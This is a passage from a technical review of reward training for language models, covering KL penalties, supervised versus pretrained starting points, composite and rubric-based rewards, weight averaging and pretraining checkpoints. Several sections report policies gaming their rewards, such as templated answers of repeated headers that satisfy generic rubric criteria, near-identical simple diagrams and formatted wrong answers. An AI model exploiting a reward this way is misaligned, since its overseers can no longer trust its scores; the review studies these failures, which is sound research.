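The mask did not replace the KL penalty either. With no limit on the divergence, NLPO's perplexity rose to 41.4 and its share of distinct word pairs fell to 20.1%, almost exactly as with PPO. This makes sense because the masking policy is a recent copy of the policy itself, whereas the reference model in a KL penalty stays fixed. If the policy drifts towards stock praise, the mask soon starts to exclude the alternatives.

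A mask taken from a poor model can also make the text worse. On CommonGen without supervised fine-tuning, people rated NLPO's sentences 2.00 for coherence and PPO's 2.84. Ramamurthy and colleagues warn that a mask that carries no information about the task removes the wrong tokens. After supervised fine-tuning, NLPO scored slightly higher than PPO, at 4.25 to 4.14.

### A chat model without the supervised stage

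Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tried leaving out supervised fine-tuning with a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA with extra training on Chinese text. They normally fine-tuned the policy on a million example instructions and answers before reinforcement learning. For the comparison, they skipped this stage but kept their most stable version of PPO, which includes a KL penalty and some continued training on pretraining text.

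The paper reports that starting the policy without supervised fine-tuning led to a severe loss of language ability and lower rewards than starting with it, and concludes that a supervised policy is "indispensable in RLHF". But changing the starting point of the critic, the network that predicts future reward during training, made little difference to the final result.

This is one of the few results in which a policy with pretrained weights did badly on both reward and language. It differs from joint decline as Lee and Lim describe it, because the reward was only lower than in another run and could still have risen during training. The evidence is a single set of curves. Calling the supervised stage "indispensable" is too strong as a general rule, since GPT-2 and T5 learned some tasks without it. A chat model has more to learn before its answers are worth rewarding, because a base model may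 respond to a question by continuing it.

The supervised start also led to problems. With ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 found the answers better. The policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Its answers grew longer and their perplexity fell, whereas in the film reviews perplexity rose. The results differ because Zheng and colleagues calculated perplexity from the policy's own probabilities, so a low value meant that the policy assigned high probability to its usual patterns, while Ramamurthy and colleagues scored the reviews with GPT-2. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 kept training stable for longer.

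### Good answers with less variety

Reward training from a supervised start can make answers more alike even when it improves them. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with the same model after PPO. GPT-4 more often preferred the PPO model's summaries, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which neither model had been trained to summarise.

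To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and compared them by word sequence, by meaning (using a sentence-embedding model), and by how often the summaries contradicted one another. Among summaries of the same post, reward training sharply reduced variety on the first two measures but made no meaningful difference to the third. Variety across summaries of different posts also fell, though much less, so the policy had moved slightly towards one style regardless of the input.

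The reward model alone does not explain that shift in style. When Kirk and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 samples from the supervised model, variety across posts stayed about the same or rose. They found no clear loss of variety in a separate instruction-following test, but they suspect their measures work poorly on long answers.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected, but also lowered their variety further. This is odd, because a sufficiently heavy penalty must eventually make the optimal policy a copy of the supervised model, which had more variety. Either the penalties tested were too light to do this, or training did not get close to the optimum. In the film reviews, tighter limits did preserve variety, so the result may depend on the task or the settings.

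### Too little and too much supervised fine-tuning

By 2026, researchers were also asking how long supervised fine-tuning should last. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with Qwen3 models that already reasoned at length before answering but almost never used the Python tool available to them. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, taught them to use it. Reward training followed, with a reward only for correct answers.

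They saved the 30-billion-parameter model at several points during supervised fine-tuning and started reward training from three of them:

| Supervised epochs | State of the model | Reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the tool often, but to little purpose | Collapsed |
| 8 | Uses results from the tool in its reasoning | Usable start |
| 16 | Most accurate on first attempts, but has begun to copy the teacher's quirks | Collapsed |

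The failure after one epoch resembles the CommonGen runs from pretrained T5. The model had learned the outward form of the task, and reward training amplified its mistakes. The failure after 16 epochs is harder to explain, because that model answered more questions correctly on the first attempt than the model after 8 epochs.

Cheng and colleagues trace it to a mismatch between two programs. Large training runs use one to generate text and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. This gap was about five times as large for the model from epoch 16, which they think had overfitted to the teacher. They also think that text returned by the tool, which the model did not write, made it more likely to produce tokens of extremely low probability, and such tokens make the updates unreliable. They recommend using answer length and pass@k,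 the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts, to choose a starting point.

Training also collapsed here, despite a good start, when the researchers made four updates from each batch of generated text. It became stable when they used fresh text for every update.

Supervised fine-tuning can itself introduce degenerate text. When a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on tool-use examples had to work without the tool, it still wrote programs, made up their output and kept revising the programs until it reached its length limit. It failed to finish 44% of its answers, and its accuracy on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Adding examples of reasoning without tools to the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%.

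### Why the best supervised model can be a poor start

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem in logic puzzles. They fine-tuned models with many supervised objectives, then gave each model the same reward training, which changed the objectives' ranking considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the objective that scored best before reward training scored worst after it. That objective trains the model only on tokens to which it already assigns fairly high probability.

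Their explanation is that the two stages train on text from different sources. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to continue solutions written by another model (the teacher), while in reward training it has to continue its own. A step that works well for the teacher may lead the model to a point from which it cannot finish the solution, and practice on the teacher's later steps helps little if the model would never write them.

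Their method, PEAR, therefore gives less weight to tokens that lead to such continuations. In its token-level form, a token's weight is the probability the student gives the rest of the example, divided by the probability the teacher gives it, with an optional discount for distance. If the teacher gives the two remaining tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the student gives them 0.3 and 0.2, the weight is 0.06/0.72, or about 0.08, so the student learns very little from the token before them. In practice, PEAR limits how large or small the weights can get, because a product over hundreds of tokens can vary greatly.

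After the same reward training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 38.3% accuracy on logic puzzles when prepared with PEAR, up from 13.1% with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, PEAR raised the share of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition solved within eight attempts from 5% to 35%. These scores measure correct answers and are only weak evidence of fluency. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the weights of models prepared with PEAR changed less during reward training, so a model may need less correction at that stage if its earlier fine-tuning suits its own writing.

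## Training on several rewards at once

Most rewards so far have been single scores, which a pretrained policy could often raise with text nobody would want. Combining several scores might prevent this, since bad text that scores well on one may not score well on the others. But a composite reward also needs weights, and each component can stop tracking quality at a different point in training. In the experiments below, policies that started from pretrained models still learned to write degenerate text under composite rewards. In one case, the choice of weights mattered as much as the starting model.

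### Two rewards for a line of dialogue

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations from DailyDialog, which Ramamurthy and colleagues had also used. Both component rewards compare the policy's reply with the line a person wrote. One is METEOR, the measure of overlapping wording. The other is 1 if a classifier assigns both lines the same intent, such as informing, asking or directing, and 0 otherwise.

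Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2 on one reward component at a time, without a KL penalty, to find out where each stops being useful. In both cases a separate evaluation score rose and then fell, as Gao and colleagues had found with a single learned reward. Moskovitz and colleagues use "proxy point" for the component's reward at which the evaluation score peaks.

Two proxy points found separately may not be the best pair, because training on one component usually changes the other as well. Suppose, for illustration, that quality is highest when both rewards equal 3 and falls with the squared distance from that point. If training on the first reward leaves the second unchanged, quality peaks when the first reaches 3. If both start at 0 and the second rises half as fast, quality peaks when the first reaches 3.6, because the second is still approaching 3 and its improvement partly offsets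 the loss from the first going past 3. Where quality peaks therefore depends on the correlation between the rewards.

To handle this, the researchers plotted the evaluation score against both rewards, fitted a surface to the points and took its maximum. This joint maximum differed from the peaks found for each reward separately, and training towards it worked better than training towards those peaks. The main experiments used targets of 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

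### Targets in place of weights

The usual approach adds the components together with fixed weights and penalises the KL divergence. The best method in the paper, ξ-PPO, turns this around. It keeps the policy as close as possible to pretrained GPT-2 while requiring each reward to equal its target. If β is the reference model, rᵢ is a component reward and θᵢ is its target, the objective is

L(π, μ) = −KL(π‖β) + Σᵢ μᵢ · (E[rᵢ(y)] − θᵢ).

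The weights μᵢ, called Lagrange multipliers, change during training. Updates to the policy raise L, while updates to the multipliers lower it. If METEOR is at 0.20, which is 0.03 below its target, its multiplier rises and METEOR counts for more. If METEOR climbs to 0.25, above the target, the multiplier falls and can become negative, in which case training pushes METEOR back down.

For fixed multipliers, the best policy gives each text a probability proportional to β(y) · exp(Σᵢ μᵢ · rᵢ(y)). This is the earlier closed form with the multipliers in place of 1/λ. In effect, the designer chooses a reward level and training finds the penalty weight that produces it, although the actual algorithm limits each multiplier to between −1 and 1.

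In the earlier example with three replies, the policy gives the repetitive reply 1.2% of the time when the target reward is 1.34 (a multiplier of 0.5) and 87.9% of the time when the target is 5.51 (a multiplier of 2). So a pretrained reference model keeps degenerate text rare only if the target is not too high.

The experiments support this. When the targets were 10% too high, training did little to keep the model close to GPT-2, and the evaluation score was worse. When they were 10% too low, the score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With the fitted targets, ξ-PPO scored slightly higher than a variant that only required each reward to reach at least its target. Both beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten runs to tune those weights, as many as they used to find the targets. Another variant maximised the rewards while also capping them. It did worse,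 probably because these two aims conflict and made training unstable.

In runs three times the normal length, ξ-PPO was more stable than ordinary PPO. But one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the normal length, and that run's METEOR and evaluation scores dropped.

The evaluation score is only weak evidence about fluency. It averages three measures of overlap with the human reply and three measures of diversity, one of which is maximum reply length. Moskovitz and colleagues chose it because it falls when either reward rises too far, and did not intend it to model human preferences. In one sample conversation, a patient describes a sore throat and a doctor proposes an examination. For the patient's next line, the ξ-PPO policy produces the question "Do you have any fever?" followed by the answer "No". This reply has the highest evaluation score among those from the six methods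 shown.

The method also needs some trusted measure of quality. A version that adjusts the targets within a single run reduces the total amount of training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later adapted the method to a single learned reward model, which avoids the problem of interactions between reward components.

### Business diagrams from two starting points

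*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* varies both the starting model and the way the reward combines its components. The policies read a description of a business process and write a diagram of it in a structured format. The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- Syntactic quality covers 16 rules of the diagram notation.
- Pragmatic quality covers 15 measures of how easy the diagram is to follow.
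- Semantic quality covers 7 measures of similarity to a reference diagram.

Output that a program cannot convert into a valid diagram normally gets a reward of −1. The published objective has no KL penalty.

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B were already instruction-tuned, so a run without a supervised start skipped only the fine-tuning on diagrams. The table gives the number of valid outputs for 105 test descriptions and the average quality of those outputs.

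| Model | Supervised start | Reward training | Syntactic | Pragmatic | Semantic | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Yes | None | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Llama | Yes | Equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Llama | No | Equal weights | 0.664 | 0.885 | 0.546 | 88 |
| Llama | Yes | Equal weights, second program | 0.869 | 0.923 | 0.592 | 101 |
| Llama | No | Equal weights, second program | 0.839 | 0.937 | 0.577 | 39 |
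| Llama | Yes | Extra weight on syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama | No | Extra weight on semantics | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.588 | 93 |
| Qwen | Yes | None | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
| Qwen | Yes | Equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen | No | Equal weights | 0.875 | 0.920 | 0.601 | 94 |
| Qwen | Yes | Equal weights, invalid output scores 0 | 0.750 | 0.964 | 0.547 | 104 |

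For Llama with equally weighted rewards, supervised fine-tuning before reward training raised pragmatic quality by 0.049 and semantic quality by 0.036, on top of the 0.262 gain in syntactic quality. These differences include only descriptions for which both policies produced valid diagrams. Without fine-tuning, Llama reached 0.885 on pragmatic quality, which rewards simple diagrams, but its syntactic quality stayed near 0.664.

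The paper attributes the gap to noise in ranking diagrams that are all poor. Such noise can matter because of how the training algorithm scales rewards. The algorithm samples four diagrams for each description, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards are 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last diagram gets the same advantage as it would if they were 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so small accidental differences can cause updates as large as those from big differences. On this account, fine-tuning helps because the model then produces diagrams whose differences in reward reflect real differences in quality.

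This is plausible, but other rows in the table suggest it is incomplete. With extra weight on semantics, Llama reached 0.867 on syntactic quality without a supervised start, and 93 of its outputs were valid. The "second program" rows use a separate implementation of the same reward. In those rows, the syntactic gap between the two starts was only 0.030, although skipping fine-tuning cut valid outputs from 101 to 39. Each configuration was run only once, so chance may account for part of the 0.262 difference.

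A supervised start did not guarantee good syntax either. When syntax had three times the weight of each other score, the fine-tuned Llama ended with a syntax score of 0.662. Its three scores nearly matched those of the equal-weight run without fine-tuning, which suggests that both runs settled on similar simple diagrams. For Llama, putting extra weight on any one score lowered that score compared with equal weights. The paper suggests that a fine-tuned policy's four diagrams differ too little on any single score for that score to guide training well.

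Fine-tuning did not significantly change Qwen's syntactic or pragmatic quality, but lowered its semantic quality by 0.032. The paper suggests that Qwen could already write structured output and that fine-tuning restricted it to the patterns in the training diagrams.

Qwen degenerated most obviously when invalid output scored 0 instead of −1. The policy used nearly the same simple template for every description, and the standard deviation of its syntactic scores fell to 0.002. Pragmatic quality and the number of valid outputs were both higher than with the −1 penalty, so neither measure revealed the problem.

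The penalty made no significant difference to Llama. The paper says this is because the fine-tuned Llama rarely produced invalid output, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 36 of its 105 diagrams were valid before reward training.

### Dozens of criteria and one judge

A reward with many more components can fail in a similar way. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria for a good answer, averaging about 30 criteria for medicine and 27 for science. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each model's answers to separate test questions.

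For the 8-billion-parameter policy, both judges' scores on the medical test rose for about 240 steps. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. Answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the length limit. Many rubrics contain the same generic criteria, such as being well organised, so one template can earn reward on many questions.

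At every training step, rubric dropout removes a random subset of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% to 50%. It scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Lee and Lim's reward dropout is a different method, which removes low-scoring texts rather than parts of the reward.

Suppose one answer beats its group's average by 6 points on a single criterion, while another beats it by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being hidden, both advantages average 3 points. But the first answer's advantage is either 0 or 6, while the second's is between 2 and 4 about 78% of the time. The first signal is much noisier, so the model may be slower to learn shortcuts that exploit one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

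The table shows the stronger judge's average score, in per cent, over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size | Test | No dropout | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | Medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | Medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

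Dropout mainly reduced the decline after each run's peak score. It made little difference to the peak itself or to the reward on the full training rubrics. Even with half the criteria hidden, the 8-billion-parameter policy still lost 16.4 points on the science test. On the medical task, hiding about 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse result than hiding none.

Almost every result comes from one run. An exception is the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria hidden. Its second run scored 23.1, just below the run without dropout, so the apparent 3-point gain may be noise. The science results are more convincing because both dropout rates helped at all three model sizes.

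Dropout works less well when criteria restate one another. If a rubric contains two versions of the same requirement, independent 50% dropout hides both only a quarter of the time. Dropping them as a block hides both half the time. Yang and colleagues report that this block dropout gained 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain again comes from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. In an earlier pair of runs, however, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

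They also tried the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. This scored 27.0 on the medical test, below the 28.2 without any intervention. As with the business diagrams, concentrating the reward on fewer components made the result worse.

### Averaging policies that share a start

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train a separate copy of the same pretrained model on each reward and then average the copies' network weights. If two copies have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the combined model has weights (1 − a) · θ₁ + a · θ₂. A developer can wait until after training to decide how much each reward should count, and then set a accordingly.

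For text, Rame and colleagues used an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. In the summarisation tasks, one reward model scored completeness and the other scored factual accuracy. The averaged policies scored better than a straight line between the two specialised policies' scores. They also came close to policies trained on weighted sums of the rewards, a method that needs a new training run for every choice of weights. Measured by how far the results fell short of an ideal point, where lower is better, averaging was slightly worse than weighted sums for news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better for Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

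Averaging weights depends on the shared starting point because separately trained networks can store the same skill in different places. For example, a network might have two hidden units, each of which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. With input weights of 1 and −1 and output weights of 1 and −1, the network returns whatever number it receives. Swapping the two units changes both pairs of weights to −1 and 1, but the network still returns the same number. Averaging the weights of these two networks makes every weight zero, so the resulting network always returns 0.

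Policies that start from the same pretrained model usually stay close enough to avoid this problem. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work showing that averaging fails for networks trained from scratch, but their own text experiments did not include a randomly initialized model. Averaging still worked on news summaries when they trained for twice as many epochs.

In this method, the pretrained start makes the specialised policies compatible, which is different from keeping their text fluent. The results suggest that developers can choose among many good compromises between two rewards after training, if the rewards do not conflict too strongly. In an image-captioning test with METEOR as one of the two rewards, training on the combined reward worked better than averaging. Rame and colleagues expect averaging to work less well when rewards directly oppose each other.

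Text that balances completeness and factual accuracy well could still read badly, because neither reward measures fluency directly. If both reward models overrate the same awkward phrasing, both policies may learn it, and averaging them would probably keep it. The text runs also used a KL penalty and produced at most 32 tokens, which left little room for long repetitive loops. To test whether the shared start itself protects fluency, researchers would need to train the policies without that penalty, let them write longer texts and have people read the results.

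## How much pretraining the starting model needs

The comparisons so far have mostly used starting models that were either randomly initialized or fully pretrained, but a developer can stop pretraining at any point and begin reward training from there. With no pretraining, a policy learned almost nothing about writing from reward unless a pretrained model limited its choice of words. A model with only 8% of its planned pretraining could already learn school mathematics from reward, though not reliably.

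### Learning to write from reward alone

In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) trained small recurrent networks from random weights to write questions about pictures. The policy receives a picture and an answer, such as a photograph of a cat and the word "black", and has to write a question that fits both. A separate model then answers the question using the picture. The closer its answer is to the intended one, the higher the reward.

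Their method, TrufLL, lets the policy pick only words whose probability under a fixed pretrained language model is above a threshold at each step. The mask in Ramamurthy and colleagues' NLPO restricts word choice in a similar way, but it uses a recent copy of the policy instead of a fixed pretrained model.

The language model isn't given the picture. It can rule out words that don't fit the sentence, but the policy has to learn which of the remaining words fit the picture. In the simpler of two tests, the pictures show computer-generated blocks and the vocabulary has 86 words. The threshold leaves about four of them on average at each step, which cuts the number of possible ten-word questions from about 10¹⁹ to about 3 million.

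The harder test used photographs and 14,810 words. The table shows how often the question-answering model's top answer was the intended one. In the rows marked "task model", the language model was trained on the dataset's own questions. The "outside model" was trained on other text. For photographs, it was GPT-2, which was also used to calculate the perplexity in the last column.

| Training | Right answer, blocks | Right answer, photographs | Perplexity, photographs |
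|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 30% | 38% | 24 |
| Supervised, then reward | 44% | 41% | 50 |
| Random start, reward only | 17% | 1% | about 1,000,000 |
| Random start, KL penalty, outside model | 17% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| Random start, KL penalty, task model | 14% | 11% | about 100 |
| TrufLL, outside model | 48% | 34% | 24 |
| TrufLL, task model | 56% | 35% | about 100 |

The two rows with a KL penalty combine a random start with a pretrained reference model. That combination moved the first update in the right direction in the earlier example with three replies, but with thousands of words to choose from, the policy did not learn the task. For the picture of the cat, the policy penalised for diverging from GPT-2 wrote "The the first time is a bit of the way", which has nothing to do with the picture. Martin and colleagues conclude that the penalty encourages text that resembles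 the language model's but doesn't teach the policy to use the picture.

TrufLL came close to the supervised policies on photographs and beat them on pictures of blocks. In a comparison of questions about photographs, 53 people judged the language of TrufLL with GPT-2 to be about as good as the supervised policy's, though its questions suited the pictures less well. TrufLL's questions about blocks varied little, and ten questions about the same picture and answer were nearly identical. Perplexity rose from 24 to 50 when reward training followed supervised training, but this rise may not be real, because another table in the paper lists the supervised policy's perplexity as between 51 and 62.

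Although the policy starts from scratch, this experiment still uses pretraining in several places. GPT-2, given 100 sample questions from the dataset, selects the allowed words. The question-answering model that supplies the reward was trained on the same dataset, and pretrained vision networks process the pictures.

A policy can also produce readable questions while a pretrained language model restricts its words, yet not learn to write them unaided. Martin and colleagues tried to train a policy that could later work without the word filter. With the task model, this worked fairly well on blocks, where accuracy fell from 56% to 50%. On photographs, accuracy fell from 35% to 7%, and the policy put only 8% of its probability on words that the filter would have allowed.

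### School mathematics after 4 billion tokens

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them from mathematical text, and started several training runs from each saved checkpoint. In the direct reinforcement learning runs, the model attempted each mathematics question 32 times and received a reward for correct final answers, plus a small reward for using the required format. Other runs used supervised fine-tuning on written solutions, either alone or followed by the same reinforcement learning. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001.

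After pretraining on 4 billion tokens, the checkpoint solved about 2% of the grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test. Reinforcement learning applied directly to this checkpoint raised that to about 18%. A common rule for using computation efficiently would pretrain a model of this size on 20 billion tokens, five times as many. The comparison favours the checkpoint, which had eight worked examples in its prompt while the reward-trained model had none, but some of the gain may still come from learning to lay out answers reliably.

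With about 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, direct reinforcement learning did better on first attempts than supervised fine-tuning with one solution per question. It matched supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, even though it used no written solutions.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, and some runs failed to improve. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (2026) reports the best of four seeds for the early checkpoints, according to its project page. The 18% is therefore what a good run can reach, and a typical run may do worse.

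The paper's appendix compares a good and a bad seed at 4 billion tokens. The two runs had nearly identical rewards on the training questions throughout. But on held-out questions, the bad run's reward reached only 10%, all of it from the format reward, so the policy was producing properly formatted wrong answers. Its accuracy on GSM8K barely rose, and the policy became less likely to solve a problem even once in 32 attempts.

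If much of the good run's training reward came from correct answers, the bad run must also have answered many training questions correctly. That points to memorisation, which the researchers suggest as a possibility, along with learning superficial patterns. The run went through the questions ten times, so it had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. This resembles overoptimisation, even though the reward came from checking answers. The problem disappeared by 10 billion tokens.

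A model that rarely succeeds gets little to learn from, and more attempts per question could give it more successes. Bansal and colleagues tested whether extra attempts help by training a pretrained model on questions that it solved at most 8 times in 64. Runs with 5 and 64 attempts per question ended at similar accuracy. Using 64 attempts needed fewer questions but more computation.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct reinforcement learning improved every checkpoint but never matched supervised fine-tuning. Bansal and colleagues then pretrained two more models, one on the original text plus 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning, and the other on the original text alone but with four times as many parameters. The extra text made the gains from reinforcement learning much larger and let direct reinforcement learning match supervised fine-tuning. The larger model started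 from higher accuracy but did not gain more. How much pretraining a starting model needs therefore depends on the task and on how much of the pretraining text is relevant to it.

### Sharpening and expansion

Researchers also report pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts, because accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show how many problems the model can solve at all. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

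Reward training sharpens a model when pass@1 rises but pass@k for larger k stays flat or falls, and expands it when both rise. The invented example below gives the probability of solving an easy problem and a hard problem in a single attempt each.

| Policy | Easy problem | Hard problem | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 50% | 1% | 25.5% | 64% |
| After sharpening | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
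| After expansion | 70% | 10% | 40% | 98% |

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly when reward training followed supervised fine-tuning, but both rose when it started directly from a pretrained checkpoint. They suggest that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, so reward training refined those solutions instead of finding new ones.

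Room for improvement may also explain part of the difference. Fine-tuning had already raised pass@32 a good deal, while an early checkpoint solves so few problems that almost any useful training will raise its pass@32. *Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL Interplay*, a summary of experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly reports that pass@128 improved only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training tasks were hard but still within reach.

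Expansion in this sense also differs from variety in the text. Pass@32 would rise if a policy solved more problems, even if it wrote every solution in the same way. Kirk and colleagues measured variety more directly by comparing the wording and meaning of summaries, and found that the summaries became more alike.

Bansal and colleagues also tested the models on six benchmarks outside mathematics. Direct reinforcement learning left the scores almost unchanged, but supervised fine-tuning lowered them by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning disturbs other skills less. The published learning rate for fine-tuning was also 40 times that for reinforcement learning, so a lower rate might have reduced the drop.

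The two kinds of training can also run at the same time. At each step, Bansal and colleagues computed one update from reward and one from written solutions, then applied their average. This preserved the general scores and gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per question, but pass@1 was lower. Lewis and colleagues had mixed the two similarly for their negotiating agents.

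### A wider range of starting points in chess

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pretrained models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on lists of possible continuations followed by a chosen line of play, and then used reward training on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every correct move in a puzzle and 0 otherwise. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and reward training, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters.

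Weakly pretrained models gained little from reward training. Within the range tested, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt roughly followed

R(C) = a + b · log₁₀(C/C₀),

where C is the computation spent on reward training, C₀ is a fixed reference amount, a is the score at that amount, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. Models that predicted human games better had a higher a, and the rank correlation between the two was as strong as 0.99. Models that had seen more games also had a higher b. For models of equal size, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised b by about 0.017, so each tenfold increase in reward training added about 1.7 percentage points more.

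Weaker pretraining also seemed to limit the score that reward training could eventually reach. For the 20-million-parameter model, the runs were long enough to estimate the score after unlimited reward training. These estimates ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for better-pretrained checkpoints.

In theory, the starting weights don't affect the best possible policy if the reward and reference model stay the same. Here, the reference model may have changed along with the starting model, but that probably explains little of the gap because the KL penalty's weight was only 0.001. More likely, the gap arose because the weaker models almost never found some of the correct lines.

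An early checkpoint can improve a lot and still finish well behind a later one, so these results don't conflict with the jump from 2% to 18% in school mathematics. Bansal and colleagues tested whether an early checkpoint could improve at all, while Shen and colleagues also tested whether more pretraining would have been a better use of the same computation. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of computation for reward training rose from 5% when the total was small to 32% when it was large.

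In both studies, the starting model's quality also predicts the result after reward training, and adding pretraining text increases the gains more than enlarging the model does. Shen and colleagues always fine-tuned before reward training, and for the larger models, reward training raised pass@1 but barely changed pass@16. Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned first.

Sharpening was only part of what reward training did in the chess study. On easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three choices, but it also strengthened wrong moves the model already preferred.

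To check whether the pattern holds in text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mathematical and general text and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with more pretraining again improved faster during reward training and scored higher after it. All 14 were past the stage at which Bansal and colleagues' runs became reliable.

### Long addition and the tokens that decide the answer

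More pretraining does not always lead to a larger gain. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch to add numbers by writing out each step. The "pretraining" data was only worked additions, with numbers of up to 7, 9, 11 or 13 digits. They then trained the model on slightly longer additions, rewarding only the correct result.

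Before any reward training, the models pretrained on a wider range of number lengths were much more accurate on longer numbers. On additions two digits longer than any they had seen, accuracy was 0%, 7%, 54% and 85%, from the narrowest range to the widest. During reward training, however, the accuracy of models that had seen longer numbers tended to level off. Vassoyan and colleagues suggest that a model that makes fewer mistakes explores less, and that its remaining errors, such as miscopied digits, are more varied and take longer to correct.

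A model that starts out strong also has less room to improve. Shen and colleagues saw this on their easiest puzzles, where the larger, well-trained models soon neared their maximum scores and so improved slowly. The chess and arithmetic results are compatible if pretraining helps most on tasks that are still difficult for the model.

Most of the failures in addition came from a few "critical tokens". For example, a model trained on numbers of up to three digits may drop a digit when copying a four-digit number, and the later steps cannot correct the error. The model's predictions are less certain than usual at these tokens. An ordinary KL penalty makes the errors hard to fix because it pulls the policy back towards the pretrained model, which tends to treat the number as shorter.

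Vassoyan and colleagues therefore reduced the penalty wherever the pretrained model was unsure. They measured its certainty at each token as

J = (H_max − H) / H_max,

where H is the entropy of its prediction and H_max is the highest entropy possible. J is 1 when the model is completely certain and 0 when all tokens are equally likely. They multiplied the penalty at each token by J¹⁵⁰. If J is 0.999, the penalty keeps 86% of its strength, while at 0.9 it almost vanishes.

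A model trained on up to seven digits learned eight-digit additions better with this penalty than with the standard one. Its probability of choosing the right critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas under the standard penalty it often fell back to its original level. Exponents from 10 to 500 gave a slight advantage, though results varied considerably between seeds. Performance dropped sharply with an exponent of 10,000, which removes the penalty from all but the most certain tokens. The policy therefore seems to have learned best when the penalty remained on routine steps and was relaxed on the few new ones.

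That division would be harder to make in ordinary writing, because a sentence can usually continue in several ways, while a worked addition has one correct next token almost everywhere. If GPT-2 with its usual vocabulary were evenly split between two words, J would be about 0.94 and J¹⁵⁰ about 0.00005. The same setting would remove the penalty at most points where several words could come next, including those where a policy could begin to repeat itself.

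### Correct answers and readable text

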